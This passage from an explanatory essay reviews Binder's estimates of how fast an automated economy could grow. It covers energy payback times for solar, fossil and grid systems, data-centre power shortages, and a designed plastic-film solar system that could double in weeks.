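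The growth rates are for an economy with a very different mix of industries from today's. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output in today's American economy to 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition as an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes while investors add a share of GDP each year. The sector's long-run growth rate does not depend on how much they add. If the sector grows at 0.59 a year, GDP elsewhere stays constant, and investors add 5% of GDP a year, the sector's capital will equal a full year of GDP after about 4.3 years. Doubling the investors' contribution would shorten this by only one year.

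The calculation has weaknesses that more detail would not easily fix. The tables are in dollars, so an industry that sells many different products gets one average mix of inputs for all of them. Data on equipment exist for only about 70 broad groups, so the calculation gives each of the 398 industries the figure for its group. Binder also found broadly similar rates for 18 rich countries using coarser data, so the result does not depend on some peculiarity of American industry. With those data, the American rate was 0.54 instead of 0.61.

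The choice of power source makes a larger difference. In the same work, running everything on nuclear electricity lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.50 at projected 2030 costs. Solar power with four hours of batteries lowers it to 0.45. Four hours of storage is not enough to power a solar grid through the night, so a grid that relied only on solar would grow even more slowly.

### Why solar power slows the calculated growth

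The fourth part of the series asks how much of its own output each industry needs in order to expand. This includes indirect needs, such as the electricity that goes into the steel in a power station. Converted to days, Binder's results for several industries are:

| Industry | Payback with current technology | Payback in an all-electric solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
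| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |

The payback time for electric power rises from a month to 1.57 years, and the economy's maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year. Its doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 17.

Two changes explain this. Most factories, furnaces and lorries now burn fuel, so building a power station takes relatively little electricity. In an all-electric economy, every stage of that work draws on the power supply it is meant to expand. Solar farms also need much more equipment per unit of electricity than fuel-burning stations, because their owners pay almost the entire cost before operation begins. A coal plant is cheaper to build but needs fuel for the rest of its life.

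A payback of 1.57 years limits growth to 0.64 a year even if everything except electricity were free. The economy as a whole reaches 0.48, so energy capture accounts for most of the limit in the solar case. With current technology, the paybacks for power and for oil and gas would allow growth of 12 and 9 a year, far above the 1.15 that the economy can reach. Growth is slow there because all the industries need one another's products, not because of any single industry, and machine tools have almost as long a payback as electricity. Binder describes energy as the tightest bottleneck in both cases, but only the solar case strongly supports that description.

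His figure of 1.57 years is higher than the one-year payback he takes from life-cycle studies. Some gap is unsurprising, because he calculated his figure by tracing dollars through the economy, while life-cycle studies add up the energy used to make particular materials. If the true payback were one year, electricity alone would allow a growth rate of 1 per year, and the other industries would account for more of the remaining limit. So the finding that solar power slows growth is more certain than the estimate of how much it does.

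With plants staffed day and night, the first part of Binder's series gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year before depletion and delays, while the fourth starts from 1.15. In between, Binder removed everything that industries buy only because they employ people, such as drivers' cabs, payroll systems, lunches for miners and, the largest item, offices. The fourth part also leaves out construction delays. When he includes industry-by-industry delays and assumes that AI shortens them, the growth rate is 0.68 with the offices and 0.88 without them. The figures of 0.59 and 1.15 therefore rest on different assumptions, and neither is a correction of the other.

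The two estimates for a solar economy, 0.45 in the first part and 0.48 in the fourth, are similar but rest on different assumptions. The first uses projected 2030 prices and includes batteries and offices. The second leaves out offices, and Binder's description of it doesn't mention batteries. Neither includes construction delays, which is one reason he tells general readers to expect doubling times closer to two years than one if an automated economy gives up fossil fuels.

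### The record so far

No energy system, including solar power, has grown at anything like these rates. The figures in the first two rows below come from the Energy Institute and Ember.

| | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 0.017 | 41 years |
| Solar electricity, recent trend | 0.23 | 3 years |
| Binder's all-electric solar economy | 0.48 | 17 months |
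| Limit for a one-year payback | 1.0 | 8 months |

Installed solar capacity has grown much as output has. It passed one terawatt in 2022 and two terawatts in late 2024. These totals are the panels' rated power in full sun, and their average output over day and night is about an eighth of that.

The payback formula also shows how much energy this expansion takes. If a fleet of panels grows at a rate g and has a payback time T, building the new panels takes a share g × T of the fleet's output. At solar power's present growth rate, that share is 23% if the payback is one year, or 36% if Binder's longer figure is right. Solar power could therefore keep growing at this rate on its own energy and have most of its output left over. In practice, panel makers draw on the general energy supply, and much of their energy comes from Chinese coal. For the world's energy system as a whole, growth of 1.7%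 a year with a one-year payback takes less than 2% of supply, plus the energy needed to replace old equipment.

Almost none of the world's energy goes into building power stations and solar panels, so energy payback is not what holds growth back. Panel factories also have spare capacity. By the mid-2020s, they could produce over 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, while customers were installing roughly 600. At full capacity, existing factories could double the world's solar output in a little over two years.

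Growth is slow partly because people consume most of what they produce. Binder puts the share at about four-fifths and notes that most investment replaces worn-out equipment. There is also little reason to build extra factories without workers to run them. Solar developers pay nearly all their costs at the start and recover them over decades, and they all sell power at the same hours. California already produces more renewable electricity than it uses at some midday hours, so another solar farm there earns little at those hours unless its owner also buys batteries.

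None of this contradicts Binder's estimates, which are for an economy that has no labour shortage and reinvests everything. But it doesn't confirm them either, because nobody has yet seen an industry become the main supplier of its own energy and still grow at even solar power's rate of 0.23 a year.

### Why AI data centres run short of power

AI companies seem to be a counterexample, since they have plenty of money but cannot get enough electricity. In Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, concludes that power infrastructure is a more immediate limit on AI than money or chips. American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024. The grid operator PJM, which covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, expects peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts by 2030, with 30 of those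 coming from data centres. In Ireland, data centres use 21% of all electricity. Places including Amsterdam, Singapore and parts of the United States have restricted new connections.

The 183 terawatt-hours amount to an average of 21 gigawatts, only about a thousandth of the world's energy supply. If PJM's extra 30 gigawatts of demand ran around the clock in a sunny region, where solar panels average about a fifth of their rated power, meeting it would take 150 gigawatts of panels before storage losses. The world's factories could make those in about eight weeks. But the companies lack connected power, meaning electricity that reaches a particular building at every hour, by a particular date.

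Getting that power involves several waits. A large customer asks the grid operator for a connection, and the operator's engineers study whether existing lines and substations can carry the load. If they cannot, the utility has to build more, which requires land, permits and a way to recover the cost from its customers. It then orders transformers and switchgear, and Hunt reports that electrical equipment now takes more than two years to be delivered. A utility may also hesitate to build for a data centre that could close or move before paying for the new lines.

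Many AI companies have stopped waiting for grid connections and are building their own generators. The options reviewed by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, include fuel cells, large piston engines and gas turbines derived from aircraft engines. These generators still need permits. SemiAnalysis attributes a delay at one of the gigawatt-scale sites of Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners, to permitting. Elon Musk's company xAI chose a site on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi to improve its chances of getting approval. Tennessee could not approve a power plant in time, so the company built one of about a gigawatt on the Mississippi side. The same turbines were available in both states, but Mississippi officials would let the company run them sooner.

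In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics similarly concludes that the United States as a whole is technically able to supply the gas, pipelines and power stations, and that the main obstacles are institutions and regulation. It estimates that data centres will require a 10% to 20% rise in American gas production, and that new export terminals will need about as much again. Others would use solar power to avoid these obstacles. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, the climate writer Bill McKibben quotes an industry study from December 2024 that recommends off-grid solar farms on known sites in the Southwest as probably faster than most alternatives. Neither source considers the supply of energy to be the obstacle.

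Turbines and transformers are a harder case because the shortage is physical. Binder leaves this shortage out of his model because, he argues, multi-year backlogs reflect the length of the queue, not the time it takes to build a machine. For example, if a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 orders, a new customer waits three years even if each transformer takes only three months to make. If the manufacturer triples its capacity, the wait falls to one year.

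This is a fair reply about the maximum growth rate, but the queue also shows that manufacturers did not expand as fast as demand. They remember earlier booms that ended badly, and they have to find skilled workers and raise money for a factory that will take years to pay for itself. Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, but it would not by itself make manufacturers confident that orders will keep doubling. Growth at Binder's rates requires every supplier of essential equipment to invest on that expectation at the same time.

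Waiting for permits need not slow growth, because developers can apply before they buy any materials. If capacity doubled every year and approval took two years, developers could keep up the pace by always having applications pending for three times the existing capacity, provided officials approved twice as much each year as the year before. A wait for a grid connection after construction is much more damaging, because making the panels has already used energy and they supply none until they are connected. By Binder's formula, a two-year connection delay would reduce the maximum growth rate of solar power with an energy payback time of 1.57 years from 0.64 to 0.33 a year, raising its doubling time from 13 months to 25.

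Binder's faster estimates assume that AI eliminates regulatory delay. This is a prediction about governments, which physics neither supports nor contradicts. If officials keep their present procedures, an automated industry could have idle panel factories and too little electricity at the same time, as the AI industry does now.

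## A solar power system designed to copy itself quickly

The yearly doublings in Binder's input-output work depend on the methods American industry used in 2017, and he doubts that an automated economy would keep those methods for long. In his article for general readers, he argues that they suit human workers on human wages, and that AI systems would outnumber people within a few doublings and transform production again. In the fourth part of his longer series, he therefore starts from physics and asks how little energy it could take to build a complete solar power system designed only to reproduce quickly. He allows known physical methods, plentiful robots and decades of further engineering.

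The resulting system, which nobody has built, would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Binder calculated 572 days for electric power in an all-electric solar version of today's economy. The ten-day estimate combines thermodynamics, data on the energy used to make each material, and component designs that he worked out with the help of an AI model.

### The Gibbs floor

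Making a kilogram of iron from ore takes at least 6.6 megajoules. The ore is mostly iron oxide, and iron releases energy when it combines with oxygen, so turning the ore back into metal takes at least that much energy. This minimum is called the Gibbs floor, the least energy that thermodynamics allows for making a material from its natural feedstock. Aluminium binds oxygen more strongly, so its floor is higher, at 29 megajoules per kilogram. Binder compared 123 materials and found that most have floors between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

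Industry already comes fairly close to these limits. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Engineers could reduce it by recovering more heat and controlling the reactions more tightly, but the extra equipment would take energy to build. Some processes use far more than the minimum and have still proved hard to improve. For example, manufacturers still make titanium by an old, energy-intensive method because every proposed replacement has failed.

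For some metals, the theoretical minimum energy is a poor guide to the energy actually used. Copper usually comes from ores that contain sulphur, and converting the sulphur to sulphuric acid releases more energy than separating the copper takes. Making copper could therefore yield energy in theory, but it actually takes about 37 megajoules per kilogram, largely because a mine has to dig up and crush some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

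Binder finds that building a whole solar power system with current methods takes three to four times as much energy as the Gibbs floor, so better chemistry could reduce the energy needed by at most that factor. Using less material could save far more. The energy needed per kilogram varies by only about a factor of ten between most solid materials, but one layer of a panel can be thousands of times thinner than another. A present-day silicon panel weighs around 11 kilograms per square metre, most of it glass, while Binder's design weighs 100 grams per square metre.

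### A panel made of plastic film

Binder's panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil to keep down weeds. A machine would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. In a power system that doubles every few weeks, nearly all the panels are new, so Binder designs every part to last only one year and leaves out the thick glass and sturdy frames of ordinary panels.

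The plastic encloses two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a family of crystals. A layer half a micrometre thick absorbs about 99% of the light it can use, whereas the silicon in an ordinary cell is more than 100 micrometres thick.

The cell has two layers because an absorber can only use photons, the particles of light, above a certain energy. Weaker photons pass straight through, and stronger ones lose their surplus energy as heat. These and some smaller losses limit a cell with one absorber to about 33% efficiency in ordinary sunlight. William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked out how to calculate this limit in 1961. A tandem cell, in which an upper layer absorbs visible light and a lower one absorbs near-infrared, raises the limit to about 46%. Even an endless stack of absorbers would reach only about 68%. Binder assumes 25%, so a perfect tandem cell would not quite double the output.

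A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder takes off another fifth for dust, heat, wiring losses and changes in the colour of sunlight, which leaves

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre.

The energy needed to make a square metre of panel breaks down as follows.

| Part of the panel | Mass (grams) | Energy to make (MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and filling | 68 | 1.90 |
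| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6 | 1.20 |
| Two perovskite absorbers | 5 | 0.29 |
| Steel staples | 11 | 0.14 |
| Electrodes, coatings and other thin layers | 10 | 0.23 |
| Forming and laminating the film | none | 0.32 |
| Total | 100 | 4.08 |

At 40 watts, the panel takes 102,000 seconds to generate the 4.08 megajoules needed to make it, so its energy payback time is about 28 hours. If every material took only its Gibbs floor, the panel would take 1.24 megajoules to make and would generate that in about nine hours. Nearly half of the energy goes into plastic, and most of the rest into two films of aluminium oxide that keep water away from the perovskite. The perovskite accounts for only 7%.

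### Cables, power lines and batteries

A solar panel produces low-voltage current, only in daylight, and often far from any factory. Binder divides the solar field into plots of about one hectare, each with a power converter in the middle. Copper cables carry the current 30 to 50 metres to the converter at 1,500 volts, the usual maximum for solar farms. The cables add about 0.5 megajoules per square metre of panel.

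The converter raises the voltage for long-distance transmission and adds another 1.4 megajoules. Engineers today would build it with silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks. Binder therefore uses ordinary silicon, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy. The cables and converter must carry the noon current, which is several times the average.

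Making the panel, cables and converter takes 6.0 megajoules per square metre, and the system generates that much energy in 1.7 days. A factory beside the field could run on this power, but only in the daytime.

Moving the power somewhere else takes much more energy. The share of power that a line loses to resistance is proportional to

(power × distance) / (conductor cross-section × voltage²).

Doubling the voltage would cut the aluminium needed for a given loss to a quarter, but higher voltages need taller and heavier towers. Binder finds the best compromise at around 500,000 volts above and below ground potential, with a loss of about 10% over 1,000 kilometres. Building each kilometre of line then takes 2.9 grams of aluminium, 13 grams of tower steel and about 0.44 megajoules of energy for every kilowatt the line carries. Over 1,000 kilometres the energy comes to 440 megajoules per kilowatt,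 so the line has to run for five days to deliver as much energy as it took to build.

These figures assume that the line carries a steady current. Without batteries, the current would peak at noon and fall to zero at night. Resistive losses rise with the square of the current, so they depend on the average of the squared current over the whole day. If the daytime current follows half a sine wave, that average is π²/4, or about 2.5, times the square of the average current. The line would then need about 2.5 times as much conductor to keep losses the same.

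Binder chooses iron-air batteries to store energy for the night. They turn iron compounds into metal as they charge, and the metal rusts again as they discharge. Most batteries take far more energy to make than they can hold, because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a material can store and also determines how much it takes to make. Using iron ore reduces the energy needed because the ore requires hardly any processing, but each megajoule of storage still takes 3.8 megajoules to build. The first charge accounts for the largest share, at 1.4 megajoules. The iron in the ore is more oxidised than it ever becomes again in use, so the first charge takes extra energy that the battery never gives back.

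Iron-air batteries also return only about 55% of the energy that goes into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion, so the field needs about a third more panels. But lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. Reservoirs and underground caverns could store energy more cheaply, but there are too few suitable sites for a system that keeps doubling.

The payback time of the complete system depends mainly on how far the power has to travel.

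| Distance | Without storage (days) | With storage (days) | With storage, at the Gibbs floor (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

When the transmission line reaches a length between 500 and 1,000 kilometres, adding batteries begins to save energy overall, because they allow a thinner line, which saves more energy than the batteries take to make. At 1,000 kilometres with storage, panels account for only 17% of the energy needed to build the system and batteries for 19%. Electrical equipment, mostly the line, makes up the remaining 64%. An economy trying to grow quickly would therefore gain more from putting its factories next to its solar fields than from improving its panels.

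### Adding the factories

The payback times above leave out the energy used to build the factories, which matters more the faster an economy grows.

Suppose a machine takes 1,000 megajoules to build and makes five parts a day, using 10 megajoules for each. Over ten years it makes about 18,000 parts, so building it adds only 0.05 megajoules to each. But if the economy grows 5% a day, the average machine is only 20 days old, and building it adds 10 megajoules to each part, as much as making the part takes. Binder uses "breakeven time" for how long a machine must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it, which is 20 days for this machine.

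He estimates breakeven times for the 36 processes needed to make the grid. One process uses an aluminium smelting cell built so lightly that it would last only a year. Building the cell would take about 2.6 terajoules, more than half of it for the carbon blocks. In a year the cell would make 810 tonnes of aluminium, which take about 62 terajoules to produce, so it would break even in about 16 days.

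If a process accounts for *a* days of the system's payback time and has a breakeven time of *b* days, then at a growth rate *g* its contribution rises by *g* × *a* × *b*, from *a* to *a* × (1 + *gb*). The table gives the five largest values of *a* × *b* for the system with 1,000 kilometres of line and storage.

| Process | Payback, a (days) | Breakeven, b (days) | a × b (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
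| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46.1 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 28.9 |
| Making silicon power switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17.3 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 7.9 |
| Making the battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 |
| Everything else | 6.5 | varies | 46 |
| Total | 10.4 | | 154 |

The payback time including factories is therefore 10.4 + 154g days. Growth can be no faster than one divided by the payback time, so the maximum rate satisfies

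154g² + 10.4g = 1.

The positive solution is

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day,

which means a doubling every 13 days. With free factories it would be about seven. At the 13-day rate, factories add about eight days to the payback time and bring it to nearly 19. Aluminium smelters and tower works are responsible for almost half of that addition, which is another reason to keep power lines short.

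### Delays

The equation also assumes that a new solar field starts working as soon as someone spends the energy to build it. By the reasoning behind Binder's formula for construction delays, energy spent t days before the field starts working counts e^(gt) times as much as energy spent on the day it starts, where g is the daily growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.044 a day, energy spent ten days early counts about one and a half times as much.

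If all the factories stood side by side, robots did the work and there were no queues, most steps would take hours. Refining copper and nickel electrically takes a week, but the refined metal accounts for only about 4% of the energy used to build the system. About two-thirds of that energy is used a day or two before start-up, and the main delay is waiting for the Sun to rise on the finished field. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, the average delay between using the energy and start-up is 2.4 days.

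Factories take longer. Binder allows one or two days to produce a factory's materials and a week or two to build it. Furnaces and smelters must warm up slowly so that their linings don't crack, which can add two weeks. Most factories would be ready in two to three weeks, but those with furnaces or smelters could take up to five.

| System | Payback time (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
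|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| 0 km, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Including delays, the doubling time ranges from about 9 to 23 days, depending on the design. The simplest system recovers the energy used to build it six times as fast as the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, but it doubles less than twice as fast because most of the energy it needs to grow goes into factories. Without batteries, those factories also stand idle at night, so the builders need more of them.

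The delays so far leave out transport between factories. Materials make two or three such journeys between the mine and the solar field, and each could also involve loading, storage and waiting. Binder calculates that doubling times would stay between about ten days and a month across the four designs even if every journey took twelve days. Transport energy matters much less. Carrying everything 1,000 kilometres by a mode as efficient as rail adds about 0.3 megajoules per kilogram, while making polyethylene takes 28.

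### How wrong could the estimate be?

Binder puts little weight on the exact numbers, but he thinks a payback of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials. If every payback time and breakeven time were twice as long, the equation would give a doubling time of 26 days instead of 13. The doubling time would reach a year only if Binder had underestimated all the payback and breakeven times by a factor of 28.

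Individual parts of the design could still fail. The table shows the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system with storage under less favourable assumptions, changed one at a time, with Binder's figures for everything else.

| Change | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4 |
| Panels are 15% efficient instead of 25% | 12 |
| Twice as many panels, cables and converters, to allow for winter | 13 |
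| Panels need five times as much material | 18 |
| Three days of storage instead of about half a day | 20 |
| Lithium-ion batteries replace iron-air | 28 |

Panel efficiency makes little difference because panels are a small part of the total. Binder uses 25%, the top of his 22% to 25% range for full-size modules, and cites a laboratory record of 28% for cells with two perovskite layers. Commercial modules have more conventional designs. Those that the British company Oxford PV began selling in 2024 are about 24.5% efficient, but they put a perovskite layer on top of an ordinary silicon cell and protect it with glass.

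It is much less certain that a plastic panel could last a year outdoors. Water, heat and ultraviolet light all damage perovskites, and laboratory ageing tests typically run for hundreds or a few thousand hours, while a year has 8,760. The lower layer of a two-perovskite cell usually contains tin, which oxidises easily. But a shorter life would hardly affect growth. A fleet that doubles every 16 days grows about fiftyfold in 90 days, so if panels failed after 90 days, those old enough to have failed would account for only about 2% of the fleet's capacity.

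Short panel lifetimes are a bigger problem once growth stops. Supplying 19 TW through 1,000 kilometres of line would take about 70 million tonnes of this film. If the panels lasted a year, owners would have to replace all of it annually and dispose of the old film, which contains lead. Replacement would still use only a small share of the energy the panels produce. A system with a ten-day energy payback time and a one-year life delivers about 35 times the energy used to build it, somewhat more than an ordinary solar farm with a one-year payback time and a 25-year life.

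The batteries have a similar weakness. Their catalyst, which speeds up the reaction between iron and air, has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Simpler catalysts would reduce the share of stored energy the batteries return from 55% to 50%, and the field would need about 6% more panels to compensate. But if the batteries failed completely after a few weeks, replacing them with lithium-ion ones would nearly triple the system's payback time.

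Binder's figures are also based on average sunlight, but factories need power every day. In northern Europe, a panel lying flat gets roughly ten times as much sun in June as in December. Sunlight varies far less in low-latitude deserts, where doubling the number of panels would cover most winter shortfalls and add under three days to the payback time. Several cloudy days in a row are a harder problem, because each extra day of storage adds about four days to the payback time. It would probably be better to let some factories stop in bad weather than to build that storage.

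Wind is a harder problem. A wind of 20 metres per second has a dynamic pressure of about 240 pascals, equivalent to the weight of 24 kilograms on every square metre, and a square metre of panel weighs only 0.1 kilograms. A film lying flat is exposed to only part of that pressure, and farmers hold similar sheeting down on their fields, usually by burying the edges. But a tear does more harm to a solar panel because it lets water into the cells, whereas torn farm sheeting still mostly works.

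### Factories designed with AI help

The factory estimates are the hardest to check. Binder used one AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to help design the solar power system and a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, to work out the lightest factory that could carry out each process and estimate how long it would take to build. An engineer who has built a smelter might catch mistakes that Binder missed. If the estimates tend to omit the same kind of equipment across factories, the errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

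As a check, Binder compared the ten most important processes with the closest American industries, whose breakeven times he calculated from the 2017 input-output tables. Seven of his factories break even between one and six times as fast as the matching industry. Two are slower, including the robots that install the solar fields, because construction crews now do by hand much of what those machines would do. The fleet of delivery vehicles breaks even 19 times as fast as today's lorry industry, which Binder attributes to the fleet running around the clock, unlike today's lorries.

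Binder also repeated the calculation using today's amounts of factory equipment for the whole supply chain, and the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days, not counting delays. This is the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on the AI-designed factories, although it still relies on the thin panels and cheap batteries.

Construction times have no such check. If every factory took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai plant did, and construction used energy at an even pace, Binder's method would give a doubling time of about a month instead of 16 days. If construction took a year, the doubling time would be about seven weeks. But in that case, the factory capacity under construction would have to be more than 100 times the capacity in operation, and the economy would surely run short of something other than energy.

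Slow production steps matter less than slow construction. Power switches, for example, now typically spend several weeks in a chip factory, far longer than Binder allows for any step. But they account for so little of the system's energy that a six-week delay would add only about 0.6 days to its payback time.

The calculation also covers only the energy supply. A shortage of anything else, such as robots or some of the rarer elements in the panels, could make growth much slower. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from first principles.

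Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Calling the solar design possible slightly overstates the evidence until someone builds part of it. A good start would be a single hectare, which would need about a tonne of film and a few hundred kilograms of cable and converter. A year outdoors would test the panel's lifetime and output, as well as the staples.

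### Algae, flies and rats

Before Binder published his design, readers of Forethought's research note had argued about whether solar power could grow this fast. The reader who objected that the note's minimum doubling time was too short cited a review of published payback times. Another replied that those times hold for present solar technology, but that no law of physics requires payback to take a year instead of a day or two. As evidence, the second reader cited duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a few days.

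Binder's design largely supports the reply. The film panel generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours, within the suggested day or two, though the complete system takes longer. The objection still applies to any industrial explosion that begins with today's panels, because its builders would have to develop thin panels and build factories to make them before growth could speed up.

For the comparison with animals in Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains, which can respond to what they sense. Fruit fly populations double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations, the more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar left out bacteria, some of which double in hours, because they doubted that anything so simple could build complex machinery.

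These examples are evidence that complicated bodies can assemble themselves quickly, but weak evidence about energy capture. Flies and rats eat food that plants have already made from sunlight, usually over a much larger area and a longer time. A fly population that doubles in two days is more like a factory with unlimited electricity and ready-made parts. Another reader proposed breeding huge numbers of fly-like creatures and merging them, through something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots. This proposal has the same problem, because somebody would have to grow the creatures' food.

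Algae and duckweed are better comparisons because they collect their own energy. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but only while they are sparse enough for each cell to get plenty of light. Once they cover the surface, sunlight limits their growth too. Suppose a pond holds 100 grams of dry algae per square metre, the same mass as Binder's panel. If the algae turn 3% of an average 200 watts of sunlight into new tissue, and a kilogram of dry tissue contains about 20 megajoules, they need about four days to produce another 100 grams. The film panel would collect enough energy to replace itself in less than a third of that time. However, algae build their own copies, while the panel needs a refinery, a plastics plant and much other equipment. Algae also cannot supply electricity to a distant factory.

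Another reader fairly objected to treating biology as a speed limit, since evolution has no particular reason to find the fastest possible replicator. Energy payback, however, sets a limit that doesn't depend on evolution. Forethought's experience-curve extrapolation gives a doubling time of a few hours in its middle case. Each of its 100-watt robots would need 2.5 square metres of film. With the energy now needed to make film, it cannot double in less than about 20 hours, even if nothing else requires energy. If making it took only the thermodynamic minimum (the Gibbs floor), the limit would be six hours. Doublings every few hours would therefore need thinner panels made with almost perfect efficiency, or a different source of energy.

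Nanotechnology would face the same limit. Very small machines might assemble materials faster, but their batteries would still store energy in chemical bonds and their power lines would lose energy to resistance. Binder concludes that a nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double its energy supply. If the machines could use power where they collected it, the thickness of the solar panels would become the main limit, and he does not rule out doubling times of several days.

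## Fossil fuels, fission and fusion as the energy source

Sunlight is a flow of energy that stays the same every year however much of it people use, so it limits how fast an economy can use energy but not how long it can keep doing so. Coal, oil, gas, uranium and fusion fuels are stocks, which an economy can use as fast as it can build power stations, until the fuel runs out. According to Energi Media's *The Electrotech Revolution in 10 Charts and Not Too Many Numbers*, the Sun delivers more energy to the Earth every five days than all fossil fuel reserves contain.

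Binder thinks that solar, fossil and nuclear power systems could all recover their embodied energy in days to weeks if engineers cut their materials to the physical minimum, so recovery time gives little reason to prefer one over another. He chose solar for his fast-copying design because fossil fuels are finite and release carbon dioxide, and because nuclear plants take too long to build.

### Fossil fuels

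With today's equipment, fossil fuels allow faster early growth than solar power because fuel-burning power stations need less equipment. In Binder's input-output model, the growth rate is up to 1.15 a year with fossil fuels, compared with 0.48 with solar. But new generating capacity still takes several years to build, and a high-voltage line takes seven to ten years or more, including permits, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*.

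Oil would run out first, and Binder expects growth to exhaust the cheap reserves once the economy is several times its present size. In his longer series, he puts this point at about four times today's capital stock (all existing equipment, buildings and infrastructure). People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used to date, roughly 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital stock. Quadrupling that stock would therefore take about 1,500 billion more barrels, or all the remaining recoverable oil.

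That calculation leaves no oil for running lorries, ships and aircraft in the meantime. When Binder includes these uses, the first doubling takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and at that rate the oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size. But the estimate assumes that builders keep using oil as they have in the past. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas on a commercial scale, and electric motors could replace many engines. Binder accepts that the limit applies to today's production methods and not to growth in general.

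Gas would last longer, because people have used only about 16% of the recoverable total. Binder estimates that building ten times today's capital stock would raise that share to 88%. Coal is even more plentiful. He estimates that over 10,000 billion tonnes are recoverable, about 25 times what people have ever mined, although much of it lies deep underground and would cost more to extract.

Climate change would limit coal use long before supplies ran out. Coal releases about 95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, compared with 73 for oil. Replacing those 1,500 billion barrels of oil with coal would release about 870 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 23 years of present fossil-fuel emissions. This would add about 0.4°C of warming, at roughly 0.45°C per trillion tonnes.

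Running a growing economy on coal would be far worse. If coal supplied all the world's energy and use doubled every year, emissions would total 2,500 billion tonnes within five years, more than all fossil fuels have released so far, and over 10,000 billion tonnes within seven. The seven-year total would eventually warm the Earth by nearly 5°C. But it would be physically possible for a government to burn coal for the first few doublings, and it might do so if it feared falling behind a rival.

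### Using fossil fuels to start a solar build-out

A short period of burning fossil fuels to make solar panels would do much less damage. If solar panels have an energy payback time of one year, a fleet that delivers 19 TW takes 19 terawatt-years, or 600 exajoules, to build. That is one year of the world's present energy supply and about 2% of the energy in the remaining gas. Even if all the energy came from coal, building the fleet would release 57 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 18 months of present emissions, and warm the Earth by about 0.03°C.

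Fossil energy would also speed up solar growth. If all 0.3 TW from today's solar panels went into making new ones, again with a one-year payback, their combined output would reach 19 TW in 4.1 years. Adding a steady 2 TW of fossil energy, a tenth of today's supply, would cut this to 2.2 years. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build panel factories. The benefit is temporary, because once solar output is much larger than 2 TW, the panels' payback time again sets the growth rate.

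*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) reaches a similar view of fossil fuels from economic theory. Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, added energy to a standard growth model and compared coal mines, which need continual work; oil wells, which flow on their own once drilled; and solar panels, which are made in factories. Without technological progress, coal and oil can at best keep output per person constant, even if prospectors keep finding new deposits. Solar panels can raise output per person indefinitely if they return enough energy and one of two other conditions holds. Either energy can replace the other inputs to panel-making, or the panels are made by robots that are themselves made with robots and energy. If panels return too little energy and nothing can replace the energy used to make them, output per person falls.

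In a May 2025 version of the paper, Lemoine (2025) suggests that coal and oil economies may have been necessary stages between burning wood and using solar power. But the miners in his coal economy are people, so his result for coal doesn't apply directly to full automation, in which robots would do the mining.

### Fission

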